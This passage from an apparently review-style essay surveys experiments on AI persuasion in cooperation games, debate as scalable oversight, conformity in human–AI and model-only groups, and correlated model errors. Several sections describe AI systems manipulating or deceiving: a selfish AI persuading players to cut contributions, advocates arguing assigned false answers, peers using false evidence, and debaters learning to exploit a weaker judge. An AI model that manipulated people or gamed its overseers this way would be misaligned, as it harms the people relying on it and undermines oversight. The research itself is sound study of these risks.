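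The results for different types of player fit this explanation. Among cooperative people, only the selfish AI changed contributions significantly compared with the control group. Among individualistic people, the tailored cooperative AI raised contributions significantly. Each AI seems to have had most effect on people inclined to do the opposite of what it encouraged. However, one type had far more people than the other, and a nonsignificant result for the smaller type is only weak evidence of no effect.

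The selfish AI also suggested bigger changes, typically cutting a pledge by 2 to 3 tokens, whereas the cooperative AI suggested adding about 1. The researchers had told each AI which direction to push in but not how far. Compared with the control group, average contributions rose by about 0.3 tokens with the cooperative AI and fell by 0.7 to 0.9 with the selfish one. For each token of suggested change, contributions therefore moved by roughly 0.3 tokens with either AI. This comparison is rough, because doubling a suggested change needn't double its effect. The cooperative AI may also have suggested a smaller change because pledges were already high.

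The remaining explanation is that people had an incentive to hold back. The selfish AI argued for what people were already tempted to do and gave them an excuse for it, which the researchers call exculpatory framing. Players objected more to suggestions to raise their pledges than to suggestions to lower them, even though the AI was asking for less. This is some evidence that people were harder to persuade to cooperate.

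The incentives may also explain why the selfish effect lasted. Suppose the other four players in a full group each give the average for their condition. With the untailored cooperative AI, they give about 26.5 tokens together, which encourages the fifth player to cut back, since the group can still reach the target if that player gives less than 6. With the tailored selfish AI, they give about 21.6, and the fifth player has no incentive to make up the difference, because doing so would leave them with only 1.6 tokens, less than the 2 they can expect by giving nothing. Players might also see a low total in the first round as confirming the selfish AI's warning that others would take advantage.

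Habit could have a similar effect. Møller and colleagues cite a long-running experiment by Szekely and colleagues (2021). Norms about contributing grew stronger over repeated rounds, and people then responded less to changes in the risk of disaster. So a group that starts badly may keep doing badly even if the AI's later arguments have little effect.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because the selfish AI asked for a larger change in contributions, had more room to change the outcome and argued for what people were already tempted to do. To test whether selfish persuasion is easier, researchers could have the AI ask people to give either 2 tokens more or 2 tokens less, and set the target so that groups without an AI succeed about half the time. To test the role of incentives, they could have the AI stop after the first round. If contributions stayed low, the group's own behaviour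 would be enough to keep them low.

### When AI advice makes no difference

Most earlier experiments gave less reason to expect that an AI could increase cooperation. Møller and colleagues describe three studies as finding little or no improvement. Renoux and colleagues (2025) studied feedback from an artificial agent in social dilemmas, and Shen and colleagues (2025) studied unequal access to AI assistance. The third study is a working paper by Qiao, Tabarrok, Zubrickas and Cason (2026), *Norms in Conflict: Why AI Advisors Fail to Improve Human Coordination*.

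Møller and colleagues think this is because earlier assistants supplied missing information or encouraged strategic reasoning, rather than trying to persuade people. This is plausible for a game like theirs, because a player who understands the rules still doesn't know what the other four will do, and may conclude that they should give nothing. But the experiment didn't include an AI that explained the game without arguing for either side, so it can't show that persuasion was what earlier assistants lacked. The fixed message shows that an argument for contributing isn't always enough. The chats were interactive, responded to the player's own pledge and took longer than the message, and any of these could explain why the results differed.

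People may also respond less to advice when it comes from an AI. *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024) compared human and AI advice in three games that people played only once. In the stag hunt, two players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. In the public goods game, people contribute to a common pot, and in the dictator game, one person decides how much to give another. People cooperated more in the stag hunt and gave more in the other two games when the advice came from humans. They also preferred human advice and were willing to pay more for it.

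The study suggests two possible reasons. AI advice may lack empathy, and it may give people "moral wiggle room", an excuse to act selfishly without feeling they have done wrong. The second reason would fit the selfish AI's success in the flood game. But a gap between human and AI advice doesn't show that AI advice is worse than none, and the models available in 2024 were weaker than current ones.

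An AI can also play the game instead of giving advice. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), groups of three people and a bot repeatedly contributed to a common pot. The researchers told some groups that the bot was an AI and others that it was human. Among 236 participants, cooperation didn't differ significantly between the two labels. The group's behavior predicted people's contributions. Players saw only anonymous totals, as in the flood game, so they had little else to respond to. The experiment tested the effect of a label, not an argument, so it doesn't conflict with the results on persuasion.

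### Talking to the partner whose choice matters

An adviser in the flood game can't promise what the other players will do, but an AI that is the other player can at least say what it intends to do. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) found that conversations with such an AI considerably increased cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between people and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In each round, the person and the AI chose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned nothing and the other earned 37.

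Defecting earns more points in any single round, but each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a player could expect four more. Suppose the partner cooperates until the player defects, then never cooperates again. Defecting gains the player 7 points in that round but loses 13 in each later round, or 52 on average. Cooperating with such a partner is therefore worthwhile, as long as the player believes the partner will cooperate to begin with.

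Each participant played seven of these games and knew that the partner was an AI. The AI had no memory of earlier games. Depending on the condition, people could chat with it before every round, only before the first round of each game, or not at all. The rate of joint cooperation was 45.3% without chat, 81.2% with one chat per game and 83.2% with a chat before every round. The two chat conditions didn't differ significantly, so almost all of the benefit came from the chat before the first round.

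The paper's revised version found the large effect after adding a condition without chat. The first version, from March 2026, lacked that condition, so it could show only that chatting every round added nothing detectable to chatting once. Møller and colleagues cite the paper among those that found limited or no effect, but that description doesn't fit the revised version.

The conversation changed people's behaviour much more than the AI's. The AI cooperated in the first round of 98–100% of games even when nobody could talk to it. People cooperated in the first round of 50–65% of games without chat and 85–93% when they could chat before every round. Anwar and Georgalos also cite an experiment by Crandall and colleagues (2018) in which even scripted messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and machines.

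The researchers ran the two conditions with chat in Lancaster and the one without it in Birmingham, so differences between the participants could account for part of the effect. But they recruited from similar groups of students and used the same instructions, and a gap of 36 percentage points is probably too large to come from location alone.

It is less clear whether people cooperate more with an AI than with another person. The first version of the paper compared its results with an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in which pairs of people who could talk came close to full cooperation. Cooperation with the AI levelled off at around 82%, and the researchers concluded that people didn't trust it as they would trust a human. For the revised version, they ran their own human pairs, who cooperated 69.0% of the time, 14.2 percentage points less than people did with the AI. These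 pairs played in Birmingham and had 40 seconds to chat before each round, while people with an AI partner had 120 seconds to allow for its slower replies. Changing the human comparison group reversed the conclusion about trust but didn't change the finding that talking helped.

Cooperation is easier with two players than in the flood game, because a person who trusts the AI's promise doesn't have to rely on anyone else. If an AI were one of the flood game's five players, it could promise its own 6 tokens, but each person would still depend on the other three people for another 18.

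Participants in the experiment by Møller and colleagues couldn't talk to one another. Nobody could propose that everyone give 6, ask why the last total was so low, or tell the group what the AI had advised. The experiment therefore tested private persuasion during a group task, not group deliberation. Talking might have made a large difference. Møller and colleagues cite Tavoni and colleagues (2011), who found that groups coordinated much better when players could announce what they intended to contribute, especially when some had more to give than others.

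Open discussion might also protect a group from a selfish AI. If the AI told a player that the others would exploit their generosity, the player could ask the others what they planned to do, and five players who compared their chats would notice that the AI had told all of them to give less. However, players can break promises they make to each other, and an AI that spoke to the whole group could try to undermine everyone's trust at once.

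## Opposed advocates before a judge or a panel

In a debate, every advocate has an opponent, whereas nobody in the flood game was there to answer the AI's arguments. Debate therefore provides the strongest case that persuasive ability helps a group. If a skilled opponent can expose false claims, skill may help the side that is right more than the side that is wrong.

### Why the truth might have an advantage

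*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents play a zero-sum game in which they each give an answer and take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

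In one of their examples, a person asks two agents, Alice and Bob, where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person only has to judge the point at which one agent runs out of answers, not everything that could be said about the two places.

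For example, suppose Alice tells a judge that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but can ask Alice how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 80,000, so at least one is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong one. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false figure to point to.

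Bob has to work out which of Alice's figures is wrong, which can take a lot of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, noted that the original debate proposal let the honest side simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed debates that the honest side can win with far fewer steps (a polynomial number), even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

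Most questions don't split as neatly as a count of primes, and human judges make mistakes. Irving and colleagues therefore said that experiments have to establish whether lying is harder in a given setting. They also pointed out that debate needs evidence the judge can see. For example, two agents can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

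Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. In the debate condition, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not, so a program marked which of their quotations came from it. In the consultancy condition, one model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. The judge read at most 900 words in either condition.

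| Help for the judge | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers then varied persuasive ability by having models write several versions of each argument and letting another model pick the most persuasive one. They compared 20 debaters in a tournament and measured each debater's skill by how often it won, whichever side it argued. Debates between more skilled debaters led model judges to more accurate decisions, but in consultancies, more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones.

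Khan and colleagues rated the debaters on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. If the debater with the right answer is rated A points above its opponent, the probability that the judge chooses the right answer is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−A/400</sup>)

The judge's accuracy is 50% if the two debaters have equal ratings, 64% if the debater arguing for the correct answer is rated 100 points higher, and 76% if that debater is rated 200 points higher. If both debaters gain 100 points, the judge's accuracy stays the same. Greater skill therefore helps the judge only if it raises the correct side's rating more. Khan and colleagues found that the correct side gained more in debates, but the incorrect side gained more in consultancies. They suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at arguing for the truth and poor at arguing against it, so a consultant with the wrong answer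 had more room to improve.

The judges' mistakes help explain why an opponent matters. People who chose wrongly after a consultancy had most often failed to get the consultant to reveal important passages, which an opponent can quote. After a debate, wrong choices usually occurred because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations. A more skilled debater on that side might have prevented such mistakes.

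Success also depended on the quotations. Model judges were less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, and most accurate when debaters could only quote. The researchers note that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. They tested the effect of greater skill only on model judges, so it is less certain that more persuasive debaters would help people judge better.

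### When the judge has the same information

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including science, mathematics and logic. All of the judges were language models. They made more accurate decisions with debate than with consultancy on every task, but consultancy is easy to beat when half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer.

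Letting the judge answer alone is a harder baseline for debate to beat. Debate beat it when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, except with the weakest judge. On text questions where everyone had the same information, four judges were tested. Debate significantly helped GPT-3.5 and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. It lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B, which was much weaker than the debaters, and of Gemini Pro 1.5, which was the same model as the debaters.

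More persuasive debaters again led to more accurate decisions, but the effect was small and appeared mainly when the judge couldn't see the text. Having Gemini Pro 1.5 choose the best of four arguments made it more persuasive but didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues also studied advocates that argued for the answer they would have given themselves, as an AI on a hiring panel probably would. These advocates were right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges found a lone advocate equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When there was also an opponent, judges were somewhat less accurate if the advocate was right and much more accurate if the advocate was wrong.

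An opponent can therefore make a judge less accurate if the AI advocate is usually right. Suppose a judge follows a lone AI advocate 90% of the time, whether or not it is right. With an opponent, the judge follows the AI 80% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. If the AI is right on 90% of questions, the opponent lowers the judge's accuracy from 82% to 77%. If the AI is right on only 60%, the opponent raises the judge's accuracy from 58% to 68%. With these invented numbers, the opponent helps as long as the AI is right less than 80% of the time.

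People usually consult an AI with no opponent arguing against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy, much like the quiz takers who chatted with Claude. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who felt unsure found models' true and false claims equally persuasive. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but few people were that confident. About 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

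The truth also had a smaller advantage when the persuader was a model rather than a person, perhaps because the models were more persuasive in general. If so, making a lone advocate more persuasive could shrink the truth's advantage, as it did in Khan and colleagues' consultancies.

### People judging scientific claims

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested debate on people without giving the advocates a hidden text. It analysed judgments by 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. The paper is an extended version of one accepted at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

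Each topic had ten questions, each with a true and a false statement. For example, one statement said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other said that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. People chose a statement and rated their confidence. They then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy that argued for one statement, and chose again. The researchers balanced each condition so that about half the people began with a correct belief about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist.

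The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The voting rows show results for the decisions of groups of three, and the other rows show results for individuals' answers.

| Condition | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 | – |
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
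| Debate, then majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 | – |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | – |

In the debate condition, 19 of 92 people switched from the false statement to the true one and four switched the other way, a statistically significant improvement. In the consultancy condition, 16 of 80 people switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one. People changed their minds more often after talking to a consultant but didn't become more accurate. Their confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after a debate.

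The two conditions are hard to compare directly. The debate group started at 41%, which is worse than guessing, so it had more errors to correct, and guessing again would have raised its score toward 50%. The difference between the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% could also be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval is about −6 to 24 points).

The evidence for debate is stronger if we include the two groups who read a debate before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups, 324 people read a debate. About 48% of them were right beforehand and 59% afterwards; 58 people switched to the true statement and 25 to the false one. This 10-point gain is smaller than the 16-point gain in the debate condition alone, but it is based on many more people.

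The rules may have made the false side easier to refute. Each advocate had to argue from an assigned belief about the general topic. In the debate about supersonic flights, one copy of Claude cited Concorde's commercial service, while the other had to claim that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic airliner. An advocate free to choose its own argument could have admitted that Concorde existed and misled people only about American policy.

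The researchers also tested whether reading a debate about one question helps people answer another on the same topic. After the debate, people answered the second question correctly 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the first question before the debate. The difference could be due to chance.

### Voting and talking after a debate

Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate but never met. They combined each group's answers by majority vote, or by giving more weight to people who were more confident. Both methods were significantly more accurate than the same groups' votes before the debate. The weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the majority vote.

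Voting can turn a moderate improvement in individuals' answers into a larger one for the group, because a majority is more likely than a single member to choose the more popular answer. In the earlier example of a panel of three, voting raised accuracy from 60% to 65%, but it would lower accuracy to about 43% if each member were right only 45% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence can help further if confident people are more often right. After debates, people who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

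In the condition without AI members, groups of two to four people talked after the debate for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy barely changed, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

In the mixed groups, one person talked with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers randomly assigned each model a different statement to argue for and didn't tell the person what they were talking to. Of 105 people, 53 were right at the start, 57 after reading the debate and 60 after the discussion. Neither improvement was statistically significant. During the discussion, nine people switched to the true statement and six to the false one. The 95% confidence interval for the change during the discussion was about −4 to 10 percentage points, so it could have helped or done slight harm.

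The two models may have had little to add, because each person had already read three rounds of a stronger model's arguments for both sides. The groups also didn't make a joint decision, so the experiment measured how two opposed AI members affected one person's judgment, which is only part of what determines how well a mixed group decides.

### Panels of AI judges

Language models, which already knew many of the facts, benefited less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though not quite significantly. A small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, partly because it tended to favour whichever argument came first.

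Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge information the judge lacks. This fits what Kenton and colleagues found, as well as a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues. According to Carro and colleagues, that study found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

To study disagreement within panels, the researchers instructed some AI judges to hold the true belief about the general topic and others to hold the false one. Each panel had three or seven judges, with one more on one side than the other. The judges read a debate and then discussed it for three rounds. In some panels, the judges were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In others, they were drawn from five models, and each had an invented demographic profile.

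The table shows how often judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answers during the discussion.

| Panel | Correct minority members who gave way | Incorrect minority members who switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical models | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven identical models | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

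In panels of identical models, correct judges switched to a wrong answer more often than incorrect judges switched to the right one. In diverse panels, the opposite was true. This reversal was clearly significant in panels of seven, but in panels of three neither pattern was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. The accuracy of panels of seven identical models fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance.

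Diversity may not be the whole reason, because the diverse panels included models that were easier to correct. When each model judged debates alone with a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The demographic profiles could also have affected the results, and the instruction to hold a belief may have conflicted with the instruction to revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

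Majority pressure was strongest when panels had to agree. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 25% of judges in the minority switched sides when the panel could remain divided, and 54% switched when it had to reach a consensus. Requiring consensus significantly lowered the share of correct decisions, from 49.0% to 44.0%, and almost all of the drop came from panels that began with a correct majority.

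However, the researchers counted a panel as wrong if it reached no agreement. About 16 of 386 panels failed to agree, and the net loss was only 19 correct decisions. Most of the loss could therefore have come from these panels rather than from panels that agreed on the wrong answer. Separate voting led to more correct final decisions than forced consensus, although votes after the debate weren't significantly more accurate than votes before it. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

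### When one advocate is more skilled

The debates that Carro and colleagues tested were all between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They therefore tested whether it helps to hear both sides, vote separately or use different kinds of judges, but not whether a more persuasive advocate would help, because the advocates' persuasive ability never varied. More persuasive advocates helped in the experiments of Khan and colleagues, but only slightly in those of Kenton and colleagues.

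Those two studies measured judges' accuracy in debates between equally skilled advocates, but advocates in real groups may differ in skill. Suppose having the right answer is worth 100 points on the Elo scale. The judge is then right 64% of the time when the advocates are equally skilled, but only 36% of the time when the advocate for the wrong answer is 200 points more skilled. A hiring panel that wants AI advocates would thus do better to have the same model argue for both Lee and Novak than to let one panelist bring a stronger model.

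Advocates may also become more persuasive by learning a judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe three other papers from 2026 on this problem. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker model as the judge, which raised accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that models trained through debate exploited flaws in their training signal less than models trained with ordinary AI feedback. Voudouris and colleagues argued that dishonest debaters could win if judges make systematic errors, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk.

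Khan and colleagues found that their model judges preferred longer arguments even when those arguments were worse, so they limited the length of each argument. Without a limit, a debater could win more often by writing more, even when defending the wrong answer.

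## Conformity and the loss of independent views

An advocate in a debate has to give reasons, but an AI on the hiring panel could also change minds just by agreeing with someone. If one AI argues for Novak and a second says it is convinced, the three people learn nothing from the second except that Novak has another supporter.

People conform for two main reasons, which *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) traces to the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard (1955). They may be unsure and assume that others know better (informational influence), or they may want to avoid conflict (normative influence). In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. The right answer was easy to see, yet participants went along with the others in 37% of trials on average, according to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026).

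People might care less about avoiding conflict with a machine than with a person. The same paper notes that people conform less to robots and avatars than to other people on simple perceptual tasks, but follow robots more when they are very unsure, for example when judging emotions. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), participants talked with one, three or five AI agents. Those who talked with five felt more pressure to fit in than those who talked with one, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how much they thought the agents' information had influenced them. Both measures are self-reported and may not match what changed participants' minds.

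### A second AI that agrees

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) tested whether people are more easily persuaded when they see an AI being persuaded. The study randomly assigned 480 people in Japan to four conditions of 120. In every condition, an AI persuader spent five turns encouraging the participant to eat regular or balanced meals. In three conditions, it also tried to persuade a second AI, called Yuu, which at first expressed doubt about the advice. Yuu accepted the advice in the third turn in two of these conditions and never accepted it in the other.

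In two of the conditions, Yuu and the participant also started with five turns of small talk about a habit such as exercise or sleep. The researchers measured attitude change on a five-point scale by comparing what people said beforehand about how they ate with what they said afterwards about how they would like to eat. The table shows how attitude change in the other conditions differed from that in the condition with the persuader alone.

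| Second AI | Difference in attitude change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Came round, after small talk | +0.27 | No |
| Came round, no small talk | −0.16 | No |
| Never came round, after small talk | −0.36 | Yes |

The two conditions with small talk give the cleanest comparison because they differed only in whether Yuu came to agree with the persuader. Attitudes shifted by 0.63 points more when it did. But neither condition in which Yuu agreed significantly outperformed the persuader alone, so the experiment is stronger evidence that an agent who keeps disagreeing weakens persuasion than that one who comes to agree strengthens it.

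Participants also looked back over the conversation and rated how far they had accepted the advice at each turn. Their acceptance jumped in the third turn, when Yuu began to agree with the advice. But in the first two turns it had been lower than among people who talked to the persuader alone, so part of the jump may have been a recovery from the effect of Yuu's earlier doubts. Participants had also practised judging whether an agent had accepted persuasion before the chat, so they may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

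Yuu's change of mind was no evidence that the advice was good, because Yuu had instructions to agree in the third turn whatever the persuader said. The advice was harmless in this case, but a company could use the same method to sell something to a group, and the members could not easily tell a scripted change of mind from a real one.

### Counting copies of one model

Several AIs can also agree without anyone having scripted it, because they make the same mistakes. Suppose n judgments each have an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of the judgments is nσ² from the individual errors plus n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

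σ²/n + (n − 1)ρσ²/n = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero but the first doesn't change, so the variance never falls below ρσ². *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) describes the same limit for votes in terms of an effective group size, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). If ρ is 0.6, five AIs are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to fewer than 1.7.

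Extra copies of the AI can even make a group's estimate worse. In the earlier sales example, four people each had a standard error of 10, the AI had a standard error of 5, and their errors were independent. Suppose the company adds copies of the AI whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, and the group averages all the estimates with equal weight.

| Copies of the AI | Variance of the AIs' average | Variance of the group's estimate |
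|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 17.0 |
| 7 | 16.4 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 13.2 |

The first few copies help, partly because one AI had too little weight in the average. After that, each new copy adds almost no information but takes weight away from the people, whose errors are independent of the AIs'. Fifty copies would do no harm if the group gave them the best total weight, which would bring the variance down to 9.5. A group that treated all 54 errors as independent would also be far too confident, expecting a standard error of about 0.75 when the true figure is 3.6.

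In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of quantities. When one model answered the same question several times, its answers varied almost independently around their average, but that average differed from the true value. For copies of one model, ρ is the share of the variance that comes from this shared error.

Using different models helped less than one might hope. Across pairs of models, average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme quantities. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found more shared errors among models with the same developer or underlying architecture, and among more accurate models. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong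 option when both were wrong, so the difference in findings may come from the type of question or the models tested. If more accurate models do share more errors, a panel of the best available AIs could be less diverse than a panel of weaker ones.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to voting, because nobody knows in advance which model will be best, and with 15 models some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses. Still, a lawyer who took agreement among most of the models as proof would often have been misled by an error they shared.

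### Teammates who might be AIs

People can discount the views of several similar AIs only if they know which group members are AIs. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can tell. They put 786 people into 471 groups of three, some of which included one or two undisclosed AIs. Each group used text chat to discuss one of three tasks: ranking items for surviving in the cold, deciding what a self-driving car should do in a dilemma, or inventing a film plot. Afterwards, each person judged whether each teammate was a human or an AI.

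People correctly labelled 31.7% of the AIs as AIs but also mislabelled 27.6% of the humans as AIs, a difference that could be due to chance. They suspected teammates who replied quickly or seemed scripted, but these traits had little to do with who was an AI. A computer program could tell AIs from humans with high accuracy, so the chats did contain useful clues.

The researchers gave each AI one of two personas. Supportive AIs encouraged others and looked for agreement, while contrarian AIs questioned assumptions and raised objections. People trusted the supportive AIs more than the contrarian ones (5.57 out of 7, compared with 4.87), and about as much as their human teammates (5.47). These ratings don't show whether the AIs gave good advice. The result fits the suggestion by He and colleagues that accommodating models attract less suspicion in Werewolf, although the AIs in this study had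 no hidden goal.

In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how such personas affect a team. They had 905 people in 572 groups of three work on the same kinds of task. Everyone did the task alone, discussed it for ten minutes and then did it alone again. The table compares groups of two people and one AI with groups of three people, in standard deviations. "No clear difference" means the result was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

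| Measure | Supportive AI | Contrarian AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to speak up | No clear difference | −0.67 |
| Satisfaction with the teamwork | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Quality of the discussion, as rated by outsiders | +0.59 | −0.86 |
| Individual improvement in the survival ranking | No clear difference | +0.85 |

The first two rows measure feelings, and the third measures how the discussion went. Two raters who didn't know which groups contained AIs scored the chats for sharing ideas, engaging with one another and combining ideas. If they counted the AI's own messages, an encouraging AI could have raised the score without changing how the people talked.

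Only the last row measures performance. People who had discussed the survival task with a contrarian AI, the less pleasant teammate, moved closer to the experts' ranking than people in all-human groups did. People who were the only human in a group with two supportive AIs also improved more than people in all-human groups, by 0.62 standard deviations. Neither persona clearly affected individual improvement on the film plots or the ethical dilemma.

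Since both personas improved rankings in some groups, the benefit may have come from the information the model provided rather than from its conversational style. The survival task is a classic training exercise, so the model's training data may have included the experts' ranking or discussions of it. The groups also never made a joint decision, so the experiment shows how the discussion affected individuals, but not whether the group would have chosen well.

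The two papers describe nearly the same design, and in both, people mistook 27.6% of their human teammates for AIs. The papers may therefore share some participants. If so, they don't independently confirm that people can't spot AIs.

People treat a teammate differently when they suspect it is an AI. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents talked in pairs over 40 rounds to try to agree on a shared description. People were less willing to adopt wording from partners they judged to be AIs, but this reluctance shrank when AI agents made up a large share of the group. If people identify AIs no better than they did in the chats studied by Yan and colleagues, they would be this cautious with humans almost as often as with AIs.

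### Peer pressure in groups of models

AI members may also give way to one another, as some minority judges did in the AI panels that Carro and colleagues tested. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, which studied only groups of models, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one model make a decision after reading answers from five others. Some of the five answered honestly, while the rest had instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer, using false evidence if necessary.

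The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o was right when all its peers were copies of GPT-4o. The first set of questions tests for gender stereotypes, and a short text states the answer to each. The second consists of difficult exam questions in science and mathematics.

| Peers arguing for the wrong answer | Answer stated in the text | Science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No peers (answering alone) | 93.3% | 46.8% |
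| 0 of 5 | 93.5% | 53.8% |
| 1 of 5 | 93.0% | 51.0% |
| 2 of 5 | 91.0% | 47.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 65.9% | 41.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 49.7% | 29.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 38.8% | 19.5% |

On the questions with a stated answer, one or two misleading peers lowered accuracy only slightly, but a misleading majority lowered it by 25 points. On similar questions about race and ethnicity, the accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model, also fell, from 99.5% with honest peers to 71.7% when all five peers argued for the wrong answer.

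Ko and colleagues then varied the peers' competence without labelling anyone as an expert. When the smaller of two Qwen2.5 models faced three misleading peers of its own size, it answered 29.9% of exam questions correctly. This fell to 22.6% when the larger model wrote the misleading arguments. The larger model answered 37.4% correctly when the smaller model wrote them, and 31.3% when its peers were its own size. The larger model presumably wrote better arguments, so the difference is closer to an effect of persuasive ability than of conformity.

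Longer arguments also lowered accuracy more. When a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, the smaller model's accuracy on the stereotype questions fell by 3 to 4 points. The larger model's accuracy fell by about 10 points on questions where the text stated the answer, but by almost nothing where the right answer was "unknown". Longer arguments usually contain more claims, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models were swayed by the extra claims or the length itself.

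Rhetorical style had a less consistent effect. The researchers told three misleading peers to stress their credibility, their logic or the reader's emotions. Compared with neutral arguments, none of these styles lowered the smaller model's overall accuracy, and some raised it slightly. Stressing credibility or logic lowered the larger model's accuracy on exam questions. All three styles lowered the larger model's accuracy by up to 7 points on questions where the right answer was "unknown", but had no effect on questions where the text stated the answer.

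The setup probably exaggerates how easily models conform. The deciding model's instructions were to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", and not to explain its reasons. A model that followed this literally would have to choose the wrong answer when all five peers gave it. The models tested are also old.

Newer models still conform. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to choose between two words to fill a gap in a sentence, then told each model that the other participants had all chosen the word that model chose less often. Models conformed more as the number of reported participants rose to five, but little more as it rose from five to ten. Either word could fill the gap, so conforming did not make the models' answers less accurate.

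### When following others makes sense

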